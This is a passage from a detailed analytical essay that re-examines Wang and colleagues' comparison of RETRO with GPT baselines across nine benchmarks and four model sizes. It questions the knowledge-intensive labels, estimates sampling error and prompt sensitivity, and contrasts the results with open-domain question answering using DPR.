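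The prompt format also affects scores. Biderman and colleagues tested Mistral-7B on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice questions, in two common formats. It scored 50.1% when the evaluation harness compared the full text of the answers, and 72.4% with a prompt in the style of another benchmark, MMLU. The same change lowered GPT-NeoX-20B's score from 38.0% to 26.6%.

### What a solver must know

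**BoolQ** consists of yes/no questions that people typed into Google. One question is whether the television series *Designated Survivor* was filmed in the White House, and its passage says the series was filmed in Toronto. To answer, the solver has to know that the White House is not in Toronto.

Most items in *BoolQ* don't need an outside fact of this kind. Clark, Lee and colleagues (2019) sorted a sample of them by the reasoning they require. In 38.7%, the passage gives the answer in different words, as when the question is whether Tim Brown is in the Hall of Fame and the passage mentions his induction. Only 8.5% need world knowledge to connect the passage to the question. The rest require other inferences, such as concluding that the sea snake is not the most venomous snake because the passage says the inland taipan has the most toxic venom.

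Each BoolQ question comes with a Wikipedia paragraph that an annotator judged sufficient to answer it. The guide *Your First Task*, in the harness documentation, uses BoolQ as an example. The example prompt contains the passage, then the question, then "Answer:", and the candidate answers are "no" and "yes". Inspect Evals' *BoolQ*, part of a UK government collection of tests, also treats each sample as a question, a passage and an answer. The guide describes a current version of the harness, whereas Wang and colleagues used the 2021 release, but their prompts very probably included the passage too because it has been part of BoolQ from the beginning.

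**HellaSwag** items describe the start of an everyday activity and offer four endings. In an invented example, a man spreads shaving foam over his face and picks up a razor. In the correct ending, he draws the razor down his cheek. In a wrong one, he stirs the foam into a glass and waves to the crowd. The solver needs to know how shaving normally goes and which sentences sound like a sensible description of it.

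**WinoGrande** tests whether a model can work out what a word refers to. An item might read "The vase did not fit in the box because the ___ was too small", with "vase" and "box" as the options. The solver has to know that a container must be larger than its contents and apply this to the sentence. Changing "small" to "big" reverses the answer, so associating one of the nouns with the sentence is not enough.

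**PIQA** gives a practical goal and two proposed ways to achieve it. For example, the goal could be to loosen a tight metal lid on a glass jar, and the options could be to run hot water or iced water over the lid. The solver has to know that heat expands metal or have seen the trick done. A page of household tips might state the answer.

The other five benchmarks mostly test reading and language. In LAMBADA, the model predicts the last word of a passage from a novel, and the passage usually contains anything it needs to know about the characters. RACE is a reading test with stories and short essays. Clark and colleagues note that its questions are often about the author's intent or what has happened to someone in the passage, rather than general knowledge.

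ANLI and HANS both test natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one statement follows from another. Annotators wrote ANLI's items to be difficult for existing models, and some require background knowledge as well as careful reading. HANS tests whether models rely on invalid shortcuts, such as judging by shared words. For example, "The lawyer was thanked by the judge" shares nearly all its words with "The lawyer thanked the judge" but doesn't imply it. In WiC, the model decides whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, such as "bank" in "She sat on the river bank" and "The bank raised its fees".

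| Benchmark | What the model has to do | Main requirement | Label in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | Answer yes or no from a passage | Reading | Knowledge-intensive |
| HellaSwag | Choose the likeliest of four endings | Common sense | Knowledge-intensive |
| PIQA | Choose the better of two methods | Practical common sense | Knowledge-light |
| WinoGrande | Decide which noun fits | Common sense and language | Knowledge-light |
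| LAMBADA | Predict a passage's last word | Reading | Knowledge-light |
| RACE | Answer questions about a passage | Reading | Knowledge-light |
| ANLI | Judge whether a statement follows | Reading and logic | Knowledge-light |
| HANS | Judge whether a statement follows | Language and logic | Knowledge-light |
| WiC | Compare two uses of a word | Language | Knowledge-light |

The labels separate benchmarks with similar requirements. BoolQ and RACE both supply a passage and ask about its content, but only BoolQ counts as knowledge-intensive. HellaSwag also counts and PIQA doesn't, though both depend on knowing how ordinary activities work and PIQA seems more likely to require a fact that someone has written down. The stricter definitions from 2020 would exclude all four, since people can do them without looking anything up. A looser definition that included HellaSwag for testing common sense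 would have to include PIQA too.

One good reason to treat BoolQ and RACE differently is that BoolQ's questions are about the world, so a solver might know the answer without the passage. BoolQ would therefore be knowledge-intensive if the harness left out the passages. A RACE question about the feelings of a character in an unfamiliar story, however, can be answered only from the story.

### What HellaSwag measures

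HellaSwag's correct endings come from existing text, either descriptions of videos in the ActivityNet dataset or articles on the how-to website WikiHow. OpenAI's first GPT model wrote the wrong endings, and a filter kept those that looked plausible to language models but made no sense to people. People scored about 95%, and the best models of the time scored below 50%.

Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025), in *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, argue that the wrong endings are now often too easy to spot. In one, the advice for improving the colour of a car seat is to use "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl seats". They used Gemini 2.5 Flash to annotate all 10,042 validation items and found an utterly implausible phrase among the wrong endings in 85.1% of items. The wrong endings contained bad grammar or typing errors in 68.6% of items, compared with 24.1% for the correct endings. People also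 checked a sample, and in most categories they agreed with Gemini about as often as with one another.

They then removed the description of the activity and left only the four endings. On average, 68% of the models' predictions stayed the same. Llama 3.2 with a billion parameters still chose the correct ending for about 47% of items, compared with 62% when it had the description. Random guessing would give 25%. All ten models they tested answered the same 18% of items correctly without the description.

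Memorisation of the benchmark is possible but seems unlikely to be the main reason the predictions did not change. Many of the unchanged predictions were wrong, and items that closely resembled the training set were no more likely than others to keep the same prediction.

Chizhov and colleagues conclude that the prompt "does not play a decisive role" in about 68% of cases. This is a little too strong, because the prompt and the wording of the endings can both support the same answer. The prompt also matters in their own results, where the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 scored about 84% with it and about 62% without it. HellaSwag therefore measures some common sense and a lot of sensitivity to well-formed, plausible text.

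The same problem affects PIQA but not WinoGrande. Without the question text, the accuracy of Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 fell from 79.2% to 64.6% on HellaSwag and from 86.4% to 77.1% on PIQA. On WinoGrande it fell from 58.9% to 49.8%, about what random guessing between two options would give. WinoGrande's options are single words, so their wording offers few clues.

None of this suggests that missing facts are the main obstacle in HellaSwag. If retrieval raises the score, it may be by making the model better at predicting how-to articles and descriptions of activities. Chizhov and colleagues contrast common sense with specific factual knowledge, and Singh and colleagues list HellaSwag under reasoning rather than with their science and open-domain questions. Wang and colleagues label it knowledge-intensive but also describe it as a "commonsense" dataset in the same list.

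### The best case for the labels

The strongest argument for HellaSwag's label is where its items come from. About two-thirds of the validation items come from WikiHow, and RETRO's datastore contains a large amount of web text. If the relevant WikiHow page is in the datastore, the search may find the opening of the item, and the text that follows may contain the correct ending almost word for word. The wrong endings would not be there, because GPT generated them. Retrieval would then give the model information that settles the answer and is missing from the prompt.

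A page on the same subject could help less directly. An article about refinishing a table might show that sanding comes before varnishing, and the model could use this order to choose an ending. The article would still add knowledge, though of a procedure rather than a name or date.

These arguments give better reason to expect a gain on HellaSwag than to treat it differently from other benchmarks. How-to articles also describe the kinds of practical methods that PIQA tests, and a datastore with the right novels could contain the last words of LAMBADA passages. If a task is knowledge-intensive whenever its source text can be found, the label depends on what the datastore contains and could apply to almost any benchmark made from published text.

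The best argument that retrieval could help on BoolQ is that the passage doesn't always contain all the information needed to answer the question. Retrieved text could supply the missing knowledge in the 8.5% of items that require world knowledge. It could also help a small model that has trouble interpreting the passage, by stating the same fact more plainly. The datastore in the 2023 comparison includes Wikipedia, the source of BoolQ's passages, so suitable text may well be available.

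RETRO's search method makes the model less likely to receive the missing fact. BoolQ questions average about 9 tokens and passages about 108. When padding makes the prompt end at a chunk boundary, the last 64-token query contains the question and roughly the second half of the passage. The nearest neighbour may then be the same Wikipedia paragraph, followed by the next part of the article. For the *Designated Survivor* item, that would probably add information about the series, but the missing fact is the location of the White House.

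### A practical test

A more direct way to decide whether a task is knowledge-intensive is to measure how far accuracy rises when the prompt includes a relevant passage. For a given model, let A(q) be its accuracy with the question q alone, and A(q, p) its accuracy when a relevant passage p is added. The benefit of the passage is

K = A(q, p) − A(q)

A large K means that the passage supplied information the model lacked and could use. A small K could mean that the model's parameters already contained the facts, that the task didn't depend on them, or that the model could not use the passage. A high score with the question alone would suggest the first explanation, and a person being able to answer easily after reading the passage would suggest the last.

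Clark and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on BoolQ. With only the question, it scored 64.5% on the development set, compared with 62.2% for always answering "yes". With the passage as well, it averaged 76.9%, so K is 12.4 percentage points. With only the passage, it scored 66.7%, so a small part of the rise comes from patterns in the passages themselves.

That result supports the label for a version of BoolQ without passages. In the standard version, the comparison model already has the passage, so K would have to be the further rise from adding a second passage. A retrieval gain on standard BoolQ measures something closer to that further rise.

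FEVER is the fact-checking dataset in KILT. In the version where every claim is either supported or refuted, BART, a model without retrieval, classified 81.1% of claims correctly. The best earlier system, which was given the annotated evidence, scored 92.2%. The difference of 11.1 points is only a rough estimate of K because the two systems used different models, but it is close to the figure for BoolQ without passages. RAG, which had to find its own evidence, scored 89.5%. So even on a task that meets the strict definition, a model can often classify claims correctly without the evidence, using either parametric knowledge or clues in the claims.

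The passage in this test has to be relevant. When Wang and colleagues added the top retrieved text before HellaSwag prompts for their ordinary GPT models, accuracy fell to between 24.1% and 25.2% at all four sizes, which is about chance. The largest model had scored 72.3% without the text. The researchers suspect the models paid too much attention to irrelevant material. A test that used retrieved text could therefore give a low or negative K even for a task that depends on missing facts. Adding an unrelated passage of the same length as a control would show how much of the change comes from the longer prompt.

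People can choose the passages instead, but they don't always agree on what counts as sufficient evidence. For KILT, Petroni and colleagues had three people judge each candidate passage for two of the question-answering datasets. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement averaged 0.3 for Natural Questions and 0.1 for ELI5, whose questions need long explanations.

Some benchmarks have hardly any suitable passages to choose from. No encyclopedia article would settle which noun fits a WinoGrande sentence, although it might state a relevant general rule, such as one about containers. For HellaSwag, the most relevant passage is often the item's source, and supplying it would test whether the model can recognise a copy of the answer. PIQA is easier to test fairly, because an article can explain how heat loosens a metal lid without repeating either option.

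## The nine-benchmark comparison at four model sizes

Wang and colleagues trained a RETRO model and an ordinary GPT-style baseline from scratch at each of four sizes. They tested all eight models zero-shot, meaning without task-specific training or worked examples in the prompt. At the smallest size, RETRO gained far more on HellaSwag and BoolQ than on the other seven benchmarks, as the missing-fact hypothesis predicts. That difference shrank as the models grew, and at the largest size RETRO scored below its baseline on HellaSwag.

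### What each pair had in common

The two models in each pair have decoders with the same width and the same number of layers and attention heads. They trained for the same number of steps, with the same learning rates, on the same 330 billion tokens of English text. The text came from 15 datasets, including Wikipedia and a large collection of web pages.

This text, cut into chunks, also served as RETRO's datastore, so RETRO could retrieve only text that the baseline had also been trained on. RETRO could look up during the test what the baseline had to remember from training. If RETRO correctly answers a question that the baseline gets wrong, the reason cannot be that it had access to a new fact.

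| Baseline parameters | RETRO parameters | Decoder layers | Steps × sequences per step | Baseline GPU hours | RETRO GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 126M | 148M | 12 | 750,000 × 256 | 1,240 | 1,560 |
| 357M | 410M | 24 | 750,000 × 256 | 3,600 | 4,480 |
| 1.3B | 1.5B | 24 | 375,000 × 512 | 12,000 | 13,440 |
| 8.3B | 9.5B | 40 | 375,000 × 512 | not reported | not reported |

At every size, the models trained on 192 million sequences, so the larger ones did not get more training text.

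Smith, Patwary and colleagues (2022) had assembled the text to train a model with 530 billion parameters, described in *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B*. To remove overlap with their benchmarks, they cut any run of words in a training document that matched a test item, along with 200 characters on either side. If Wang and colleagues used this filtered text, as their description suggests, RETRO's datastore would have contained few HellaSwag endings word for word, but it would still have included paraphrases and pages on the same subjects.

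The baselines were not weak for their time. In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained ten 7-billion-parameter models on 210 billion tokens each. These averaged 70.1% on HellaSwag and 76.9% on PIQA. The 8.3-billion-parameter baseline, which also had more training, scored 72.3% and 78.5%.

### What RETRO had in addition

RETRO has 14 to 17% more parameters than its baseline and took 12 to 26% more GPU hours to train at the three sizes with reported training times.

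An ordinary model with the same extra budget would probably have scored a little higher as well, and the baselines give a rough idea of how much. Between 126 million and 357 million parameters, the baseline's HellaSwag score rises by 11.9 points. If the score grows steadily with the logarithm of the parameter count, RETRO's additional parameters at the smallest size are worth

11.9 × ln(148/126) / ln(357/126) ≈ 1.8 points

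The same calculation gives 1.4 points at the second size and 1.2 at the third. RETRO's gains at the first three sizes were 4.9, 3.0 and 2.3 points, so its extra parameters could account for roughly two-fifths to a half of them. This is probably an overestimate, because the added parameters mostly process retrieved text and do not make the decoder larger. Even so, the HellaSwag gains overstate the benefit of retrieval at equal parameter count. The calculation does not work for BoolQ, because the baseline's score drops from the first size to the second before it rises.

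### How short prompts get neighbours

Many benchmark prompts are shorter than one 64-token chunk, so Wang and colleagues used left padding to give RETRO neighbours for them. If a PIQA goal has 20 tokens, the program puts 44 filler tokens in front of it so that the goal ends at position 64. This chunk is the search query, and each of the two proposed methods begins at position 65, where the neighbours are available. A BoolQ prompt of 150 tokens gets 42 filler tokens, which bring it to 192 tokens, or three chunks.

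The vocabulary has no padding token, so the end-of-document token serves as filler. In a very short prompt, most of the first chunk is filler, which may make the neighbours retrieved for that chunk less relevant. The baseline needs no padding, so the two models process slightly different inputs on such items.

Padding also keeps the prompt and the candidate answer in separate chunks. The search for neighbours uses only the prompt, so every candidate gets the same neighbours unless the program searches again partway through an answer. Retrieval can therefore change the model's choice only if text related to the prompt changes the candidates' relative probabilities.

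### The scores

Each cell gives the retrieval gain in percentage points, followed in brackets by the baseline's accuracy and RETRO's. The column labels are RETRO's parameter counts.

| Benchmark | 148M | 410M | 1.5B | 9.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | +4.9 (31.3 → 36.2) | +3.0 (43.2 → 46.2) | +2.3 (56.7 → 59.0) | −1.7 (72.3 → 70.6) |
| BoolQ | +2.5 (59.3 → 61.8) | −0.2 (57.4 → 57.2) | +0.5 (62.2 → 62.7) | +3.4 (67.3 → 70.7) |
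| LAMBADA | −0.3 (41.7 → 41.4) | +0.9 (54.1 → 55.0) | +0.1 (63.9 → 64.0) | −1.2 (73.9 → 72.7) |
| RACE | −2.1 (34.6 → 32.5) | 0.0 (37.3 → 37.3) | −0.9 (40.8 → 39.9) | −1.1 (44.3 → 43.2) |
| PIQA | +0.5 (64.3 → 64.8) | −1.5 (70.2 → 68.7) | +0.4 (73.7 → 74.1) | −1.1 (78.5 → 77.4) |
| WinoGrande | −0.4 (52.4 → 52.0) | +1.4 (53.8 → 55.2) | +1.1 (59.0 → 60.1) | −2.7 (68.5 → 65.8) |
| ANLI (round 2) | +1.1 (35.1 → 36.2) | −0.2 (33.5 → 33.3) | +1.0 (34.3 → 35.3) | +3.3 (32.2 → 35.5) |
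| HANS | −0.1 (51.5 → 51.4) | 0.0 (50.5 → 50.5) | −0.1 (50.1 → 50.0) | +5.7 (50.8 → 56.5) |
| WiC | 0.0 (50.0 → 50.0) | −0.2 (50.2 → 50.0) | +2.0 (47.8 → 49.8) | 0.0 (52.4 → 52.4) |
| Average | +0.7 (46.7 → 47.4) | +0.4 (50.0 → 50.4) | +0.7 (54.3 → 55.0) | +0.5 (60.0 → 60.5) |

RETRO's average is higher than the baseline's at every size, but by less than a point, and much of the difference comes from single tasks. At the smallest size, HellaSwag contributes 4.9 of the 6.1 points that RETRO gains in total across the nine tasks. At the largest size, RETRO leads only because of HANS, and its average over the other eight tasks is 0.1 points below the baseline's.

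On most tasks, the gain also has little relation to model size. HellaSwag is the exception, because its gain shrinks with each increase in size. On BoolQ, the smallest and largest models gain the most, and the two in between gain almost nothing.

### The two groups compared

Averaging the gains within each group directly tests the hypothesis. At the smallest model size, HellaSwag and BoolQ gain an average of (4.9 + 2.5) / 2 = 3.7 points, while the seven benchmarks labelled knowledge-light lose an average of 0.2 points, a gap of 3.9 points.

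| Average gain | 148M | 410M | 1.5B | 9.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag and BoolQ | +3.7 | +1.4 | +1.4 | +0.85 |
| The other seven | −0.2 | +0.1 | +0.5 | +0.4 |
| Gap between the groups | 3.9 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| LAMBADA, RACE, PIQA and WinoGrande only | −0.6 | +0.2 | +0.2 | −1.5 |

The gap is positive at every size, as the hypothesis requires, but it shrinks by about 90% from the smallest models to the largest. Some decline could be consistent with the hypothesis, since a larger model has more facts in its parameters and should need retrieval less often.

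The last figure in the decline is misleading, however. At 9.5 billion parameters, HANS (+5.7) and ANLI (+3.3) raise the average for the seven, while WiC does not change and the other four fall. If HellaSwag and BoolQ are compared with those four alone, the gap shrinks from 4.3 points at the smallest size to 1.2 at both middle sizes, then widens to 2.4 at the largest.

The recovery is due to BoolQ. The largest RETRO model scored 1.7 points below its baseline on HellaSwag, close to its average loss of 1.5 points on LAMBADA, RACE, PIQA and WinoGrande. It was thus slightly worse on five quite different tasks, one of them supposedly knowledge-intensive, and better on BoolQ.

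The averages also depend heavily on which group PIQA is in. It fits the knowledge-intensive label at least as well as HellaSwag does, and moving it into that group changes the gaps to 2.9, 0.1, 0.5 and −0.5 points. The advantage remains at the smallest size but nearly disappears at the second and reverses at the largest.

Smith and colleagues had already used the same nine benchmarks, so Wang and colleagues probably did not choose them to favour RETRO. Smith and colleagues grouped HellaSwag with PIQA and WinoGrande under commonsense reasoning, and BoolQ with RACE under reading comprehension. The division into knowledge-intensive and other tasks was new, and Wang and colleagues do not report whether they made it before they had the scores.

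### How large the sampling error is

A benchmark is a sample of possible questions, so a model's score would change somewhat with a different sample. For a model with accuracy p on N items, Madaan and colleagues give the usual 95% margin as

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / N)

For the difference between two models, the variances add. With p_G for the baseline and p_R for RETRO, the margin is

1.96 × √((p_G(1 − p_G) + p_R(1 − p_R)) / N)

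At the largest model size, RETRO raises the BoolQ score from 0.673 to 0.707. This gain of 3.4 points is larger than sampling error would normally produce, since the margin of error with 3,270 test items is 2.2 points.

Madaan and colleagues list 10,042 items for HellaSwag and 1,838 for PIQA. Ecosyste.ms's copy of the harness's task list includes the sizes of BoolQ and WiC, and Smith and colleagues describe a HANS test set of 30,000 items. The other sizes can be estimated from the standard errors in *tuning on eval harness*, a set of results from EleutherAI, the research group behind the harness. For example, a model with 57.5% accuracy on WinoGrande had a standard error of 1.4 points, which implies about 1,250 items.

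| Benchmark | Test items | Margin in points | Gains and losses beyond the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 1.2–1.4 | +4.9, +3.0, +2.3, −1.7 |
| BoolQ | 3,270 | 2.2–2.4 | +2.5 (148M), +3.4 (9.5B) |
| HANS | 30,000 | 0.8 | +5.7 (9.5B) |
| LAMBADA | about 5,000 | 1.7–2.0 | none |
| PIQA | 1,838 | 2.7–3.1 | none |
| WinoGrande | about 1,250 | 3.7–3.9 | none |
| RACE | about 1,000 | 4.1–4.3 | none |
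| ANLI | about 1,000 | 4.1–4.2 | none |
| WiC | 638 | 5.5 | none |

Seven of the 36 differences exceed their 95% margins, whereas chance alone would produce about two. All four HellaSwag differences are among the seven, so the loss at the largest size is no easier to attribute to sampling error than the gains at the smaller sizes. BoolQ's gain at the smallest size barely exceeds its margin.

By the same arithmetic, the margin for the gap between the two groups' averages is about 2 points at every size. Only the 3.9-point gap at the smallest size is clearly larger. The gaps at the other three sizes (1.3, 0.9 and 0.4 points) are compatible with no difference between the groups.

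These margins are probably too wide, because they treat the two models as if they had taken separate tests. In fact both models answered the same items, and an item that is hard for one is usually hard for the other. Let b be the share of items that only RETRO gets right and c the share that only the baseline gets right. The gain is b − c, and its standard error is

√((b + c − (b − c)²) / N)

The published table has only total scores, so b and c are unknown. If the largest models differed on a fifth of the WinoGrande items, the margin there would be 2.5 points instead of 3.7, and RETRO's loss of 2.7 would exceed it. The other small losses at that size might also be real. Smaller margins would strengthen the case for the gains on HellaSwag and BoolQ but make it harder to describe RETRO as equal to its baseline elsewhere.

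### Scores no better than guessing

A difference on BoolQ can exceed the sampling error and still tell us little about what a model can do, because Clark and colleagues found that answering "yes" to every question scores about 62%. None of the three smaller baselines does better than that, and the best of the three smaller RETRO models scores 62.7%. At the smallest size, RETRO's gain of 2.5 points moves the score from clearly below 62% to just below it, which could result from answering "yes" more often. Only the largest pair clearly does better than a constant answer, so only one of the four BoolQ comparisons is informative.

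HANS has a similar problem. Its two answers are equally common, so guessing scores 50%. Smith and colleagues found that zero-shot scores on HANS depend on a model's preference for one answer, and that their 530-billion-parameter model scored only 51.6%. GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters and no retrieval, scored 54.8%, then fell to 49.9% when the prompt included a worked example. RETRO's 56.5% is therefore only slightly above what a much smaller model scored without understanding the task. RETRO's score seems more likely to reflect a shift in its preferred answers than help from retrieved text.

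ANLI has three possible answers, so guessing gives about 33%. The largest baseline scored 32.2%, RETRO scored 35.5%, and the 530-billion-parameter model scored 36.6%. The 530-billion-parameter model scored 48.6% on WiC, where guessing gives 50%.

The lack of a gain on HANS, ANLI and WiC at most sizes is weak evidence that retrieval does not help, because the models could hardly do these tasks zero-shot with or without it. The useful evidence about knowledge-light tasks comes from LAMBADA, RACE, PIQA and WinoGrande, although the two smaller pairs of models score within a few points of chance on WinoGrande.

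### Six cases out of eight

Wang and colleagues support their conclusion by reporting larger improvements on the knowledge-intensive tasks in "6 of 8 cases". The eight cases are two benchmarks at four model sizes, and RETRO beats its baseline in six of them. As they predict, it does so less often on the other seven benchmarks, where it does better in 11 of 28 cases, worse in 13 and equally well in four.

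The count is less convincing than it looks, because six or more wins out of eight would happen about 14% of the time if RETRO and the baseline were equally good and each case were a separate coin toss. The count also gives a 0.5-point gain on BoolQ the same weight as a 4.9-point gain on HellaSwag.

The cases are also not independent, because each benchmark has the same items at every size and all the models trained on the same text. If RETRO does better on HellaSwag for some reason other than supplying missing facts, that advantage will probably appear at several sizes. The evidence for a claim about knowledge-intensive tasks in general is therefore closer to two observations than to eight, and the case for calling either task knowledge-intensive is weak.

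One such feature of HellaSwag may be that its endings are close in probability. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) examined models with 410 million parameters that differed only in their random seeds, which set the starting weights and other random choices in training. It found that the typical HellaSwag margin between the right answer and its competitors was 0.003 per character, measured in natural logarithms, compared with 0.404 on MMLU, a set of exam questions. For an ending of 100 characters, a margin of 0.003 makes one ending about 1.35 times as probable as another. Retrieved text that slightly improves the model's predictions could reverse many such choices without supplying a fact. This cannot be the whole explanation, because PIQA's margins are also small, at 0.031, and RETRO made no consistent gain there.

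### One training run and one prompt format

Each score comes from a single trained model, and two models with the same design and training text can score differently if they start from different random weights. The ten 7-billion-parameter models of Madaan and colleagues differed only in their starting weights, and their scores had a standard deviation of 0.21 points on HellaSwag and 0.41 on PIQA. The difference between two single runs has a standard deviation √2 times as large, so chance in training would usually change the HellaSwag gain by less than 0.6 points. With sampling error included, the margin is about 1.4 points at the largest size, still less than the loss of 1.7.

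Other random differences in training may matter more. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) reports results for three versions of a 1.6-billion-parameter model whose training text differed only in the last tenth of training. Their scores ranged from 66.7 to 67.5 on HellaSwag, from 74.2 to 74.5 on PIQA and from 62.0 to 62.8 on WinoGrande. This variation is large enough to explain many of the differences of a point or less in the table, but too small to explain RETRO's larger HellaSwag gains. Nobody has measured how much RETRO's scores vary between training runs, and its extra layers could make them vary more than an ordinary model's.

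The wording of the prompt can have a much larger effect, and Wang and colleagues warn that their zero-shot results depend on it. On BoolQ, GPT-3 scored 60.5% with no worked example and 76.7% with one, according to figures Smith and colleagues collected. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, yet its zero-shot score is lower than that of the 8.3-billion-parameter baseline. For the 2.7-billion-parameter model that EleutherAI tested, a worked example instead lowered the score from 63.0% to 53.6%.

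A change of format affects the retrieval gain only if it helps one model in a pair more than the other. That could easily happen on BoolQ, where the answers are single words and a retrieved passage might make "yes" more or less likely for reasons unrelated to the question. RETRO's gain of 3.4 points on BoolQ best supports the hypothesis at the largest size, but it comes from one prompt format on the benchmark that seems most sensitive to format.

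### The fine-tuning check

Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on one benchmark from each group, HellaSwag and a lower-case version of LAMBADA. Fine-tuning makes prompt format less of a problem, because the models learn from the training examples what kind of answer to give. Both models in each pair went through the training examples three times.

| Benchmark and test | 148M | 410M | 1.5B | 9.5B |
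|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag, zero-shot | +4.9 (31.3 → 36.2) | +3.0 (43.2 → 46.2) | +2.3 (56.7 → 59.0) | −1.7 (72.3 → 70.6) |
| HellaSwag, fine-tuned | +5.4 (35.4 → 40.8) | +2.4 (52.7 → 55.1) | +0.8 (67.7 → 68.5) | −0.8 (75.3 → 74.5) |
| Lower-case LAMBADA, zero-shot | −2.8 (29.8 → 27.0) | −0.1 (43.1 → 43.0) | −2.9 (55.4 → 52.5) | −0.9 (66.2 → 65.3) |
| Lower-case LAMBADA, fine-tuned | +1.4 (35.8 → 37.2) | +1.4 (48.6 → 50.0) | +0.8 (59.2 → 60.0) | +1.2 (66.8 → 68.0) |

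HellaSwag shows the same pattern as before. RETRO's advantage is large at the smallest model size, shrinks as the models grow, and then becomes a small deficit. This repetition makes it unlikely that the zero-shot result came from a quirk of the prompt. Only the gains at the two smallest sizes exceed the sampling error.

Fine-tuning changed the LAMBADA results more, moving RETRO from behind at every size to ahead at every size. None of the four gains exceeds its sampling margin of nearly 2 points, but all four are in the same direction. They are smaller than the gains on HellaSwag at the two smaller sizes, equal at 1.5 billion parameters and larger at 9.5 billion. Among the largest models, fine-tuning left RETRO ahead on the benchmark labelled knowledge-light and slightly behind on the one labelled knowledge-intensive, the reverse of the prediction.

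The zero-shot LAMBADA results also show how much text format can affect retrieval in particular. With normal capitals, RETRO's gain was −0.3 points at the smallest size and +0.1 at 1.5 billion parameters. With lower-case text, it was −2.8 and −2.9. Wang and colleagues suggest that the lack of capitals made the retrieved text worse. If so, RETRO learned during fine-tuning either to use poor neighbours better or to rely on them less.

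They conclude that RETRO adapts better to a new kind of text. The LAMBADA results support this, since fine-tuning improved RETRO more than the baseline at every size (by 10.2 points versus 6.0 at the smallest). The HellaSwag results are mixed, with fine-tuning helping RETRO more at the smallest and largest sizes but the baseline more at the two sizes in between.

### The abstract and the table

Wang and colleagues write in the abstract that RETRO "largely outperforms GPT on knowledge-intensive tasks" and is "on par with GPT on other tasks". The version published at EMNLP, a leading conference on language processing, has the same wording. Elsewhere in the paper, they call the improvement on HellaSwag and BoolQ "significant", although they report no significance tests.

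The first claim holds for the smallest models, where the average gain on the two tasks is 3.7 points. It holds only for HellaSwag at 410 million and 1.5 billion parameters, and only for BoolQ at 9.5 billion. Given the "yes" baseline for BoolQ, no size has a clear gain on both tasks. The second claim summarizes the averages fairly but omits the losses at the largest size on all four of the more informative knowledge-light tasks.

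In the paper's conclusion, "knowledge-intensive tasks" also include open-domain question answering, which Wang and colleagues tested separately from the nine benchmarks, partly with a modified model called RETRO++. These questions come without a passage and usually ask for a specific fact, so they match the hypothesis much better than HellaSwag or BoolQ does.

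## Question answering where the fact is missing from the prompt

Retrieval helps far more with open-domain questions than with the nine benchmarks. In the 2023 study, Wang and colleagues found that an ordinary GPT model answered 36.1% of Natural Questions correctly from its parameters alone and 50.9% with a retrieved passage. A variant of RETRO, pretrained with retrieval, reached 54.1%.

### The questions and the scoring

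*Natural Questions* (Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues) contains queries of at least eight words that several people had typed into Google and for which a Wikipedia page was among the top five results. Annotators looked for an answer on that page. For "what color was john wilkes booth's hair", the short answer is "jet-black". Lee, Chang and Toutanova made the open-domain version in *Latent Retrieval for Weakly Supervised Open Domain Question Answering* (2019) by removing the Wikipedia page and keeping only questions with answers of up to five tokens. This version has 3,610 test questions.

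TriviaQA, by Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017), takes its questions from 14 trivia and quiz-league websites. One question is which 1961 commando film was inspired by the Dodecanese Campaign of the Second World War (*The Guns of Navarone*). People who write trivia questions know the answers and tend to include several clues. Lee and colleagues point out that people who type a question into Google usually don't know the answer, so their questions contain fewer hints. The open-domain version of TriviaQA has 11,313 test questions.

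Both sets suit a Wikipedia datastore. The answers to Natural Questions come from Wikipedia pages, and when Joshi and colleagues examined 200 TriviaQA answers, about 93% were titles of Wikipedia articles. The scores therefore show what retrieval can do when the datastore very probably contains the fact.

Exact-match scoring ignores capitals, punctuation, articles and extra spaces, but otherwise the answer must match a reference answer word for word. For the question "where is the hotel used in the movie the shining", the only accepted answer is the Stanley Hotel. A GPT model with a retrieved passage got no credit for answering "estes park colorado", where the Stanley Hotel stands. The reference answer is itself doubtful, since according to the retrieved Wikipedia passages the film's exterior shots show Timberline Lodge in Oregon. Four experts who checked the annotators' short answers to Natural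 Questions judged 84% of them correct, so even a perfect system would score well below 100.

### A retriever trained on questions

For these questions, both RETRO studies replaced RETRO's own search with DPR (dense passage retrieval), the retriever of Karpukhin and colleagues. DPR has two BERT encoders, one for questions and one for passages. Each training example consists of a question q, a passage p⁺ that contains the answer, and several passages p₁⁻, …, pₙ⁻ that do not. With s for the dot product of two embeddings, training minimises

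loss = −log [ exp s(q, p⁺) / (exp s(q, p⁺) + Σⱼ exp s(q, pⱼ⁻)) ]

The loss falls as the right passage scores higher than the wrong ones. Most of the wrong passages are the right passages for other questions in the same batch of 128 training examples, so they need no extra encoding. Karpukhin and colleagues also added, for each question, a passage that BM25 ranks highly but lacks the answer. This raised the share of development questions with an answer among the top five passages from 55.8% to 65.8%.

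Better search led to better answers. A BERT model that picked the answer out of the retrieved passages scored 41.5 on Natural Questions with DPR and 32.6 with BM25. The scores were closer on TriviaQA, at 56.8 and 52.4, because the clues in its questions help a word-matching search like BM25.

However, a passage can contain the right words without supporting the answer. Lee and colleagues give the example of a question about the number of congressional districts in Alabama. The answer is seven, but a search could return a sentence that lists Alabama among seven states that tax food in a certain way. DPR's success rates therefore somewhat overstate how often it supplies real evidence.

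### RETRO's first result

Borgeaud and colleagues fine-tuned their largest RETRO model, with 7.5 billion parameters, on Natural Questions and gave its encoder the top 20 passages DPR retrieved for each question. It had an exact-match score of 45.5. Their ordinary 7-billion-parameter model scored 30.4 closed-book, so retrieval added 15.1 points.

This gain is more than twice the largest in the nine-benchmark comparison, but the two evaluations differ in more than the type of task. Here RETRO also used a retriever trained on questions and was fine-tuned on the Natural Questions training set.

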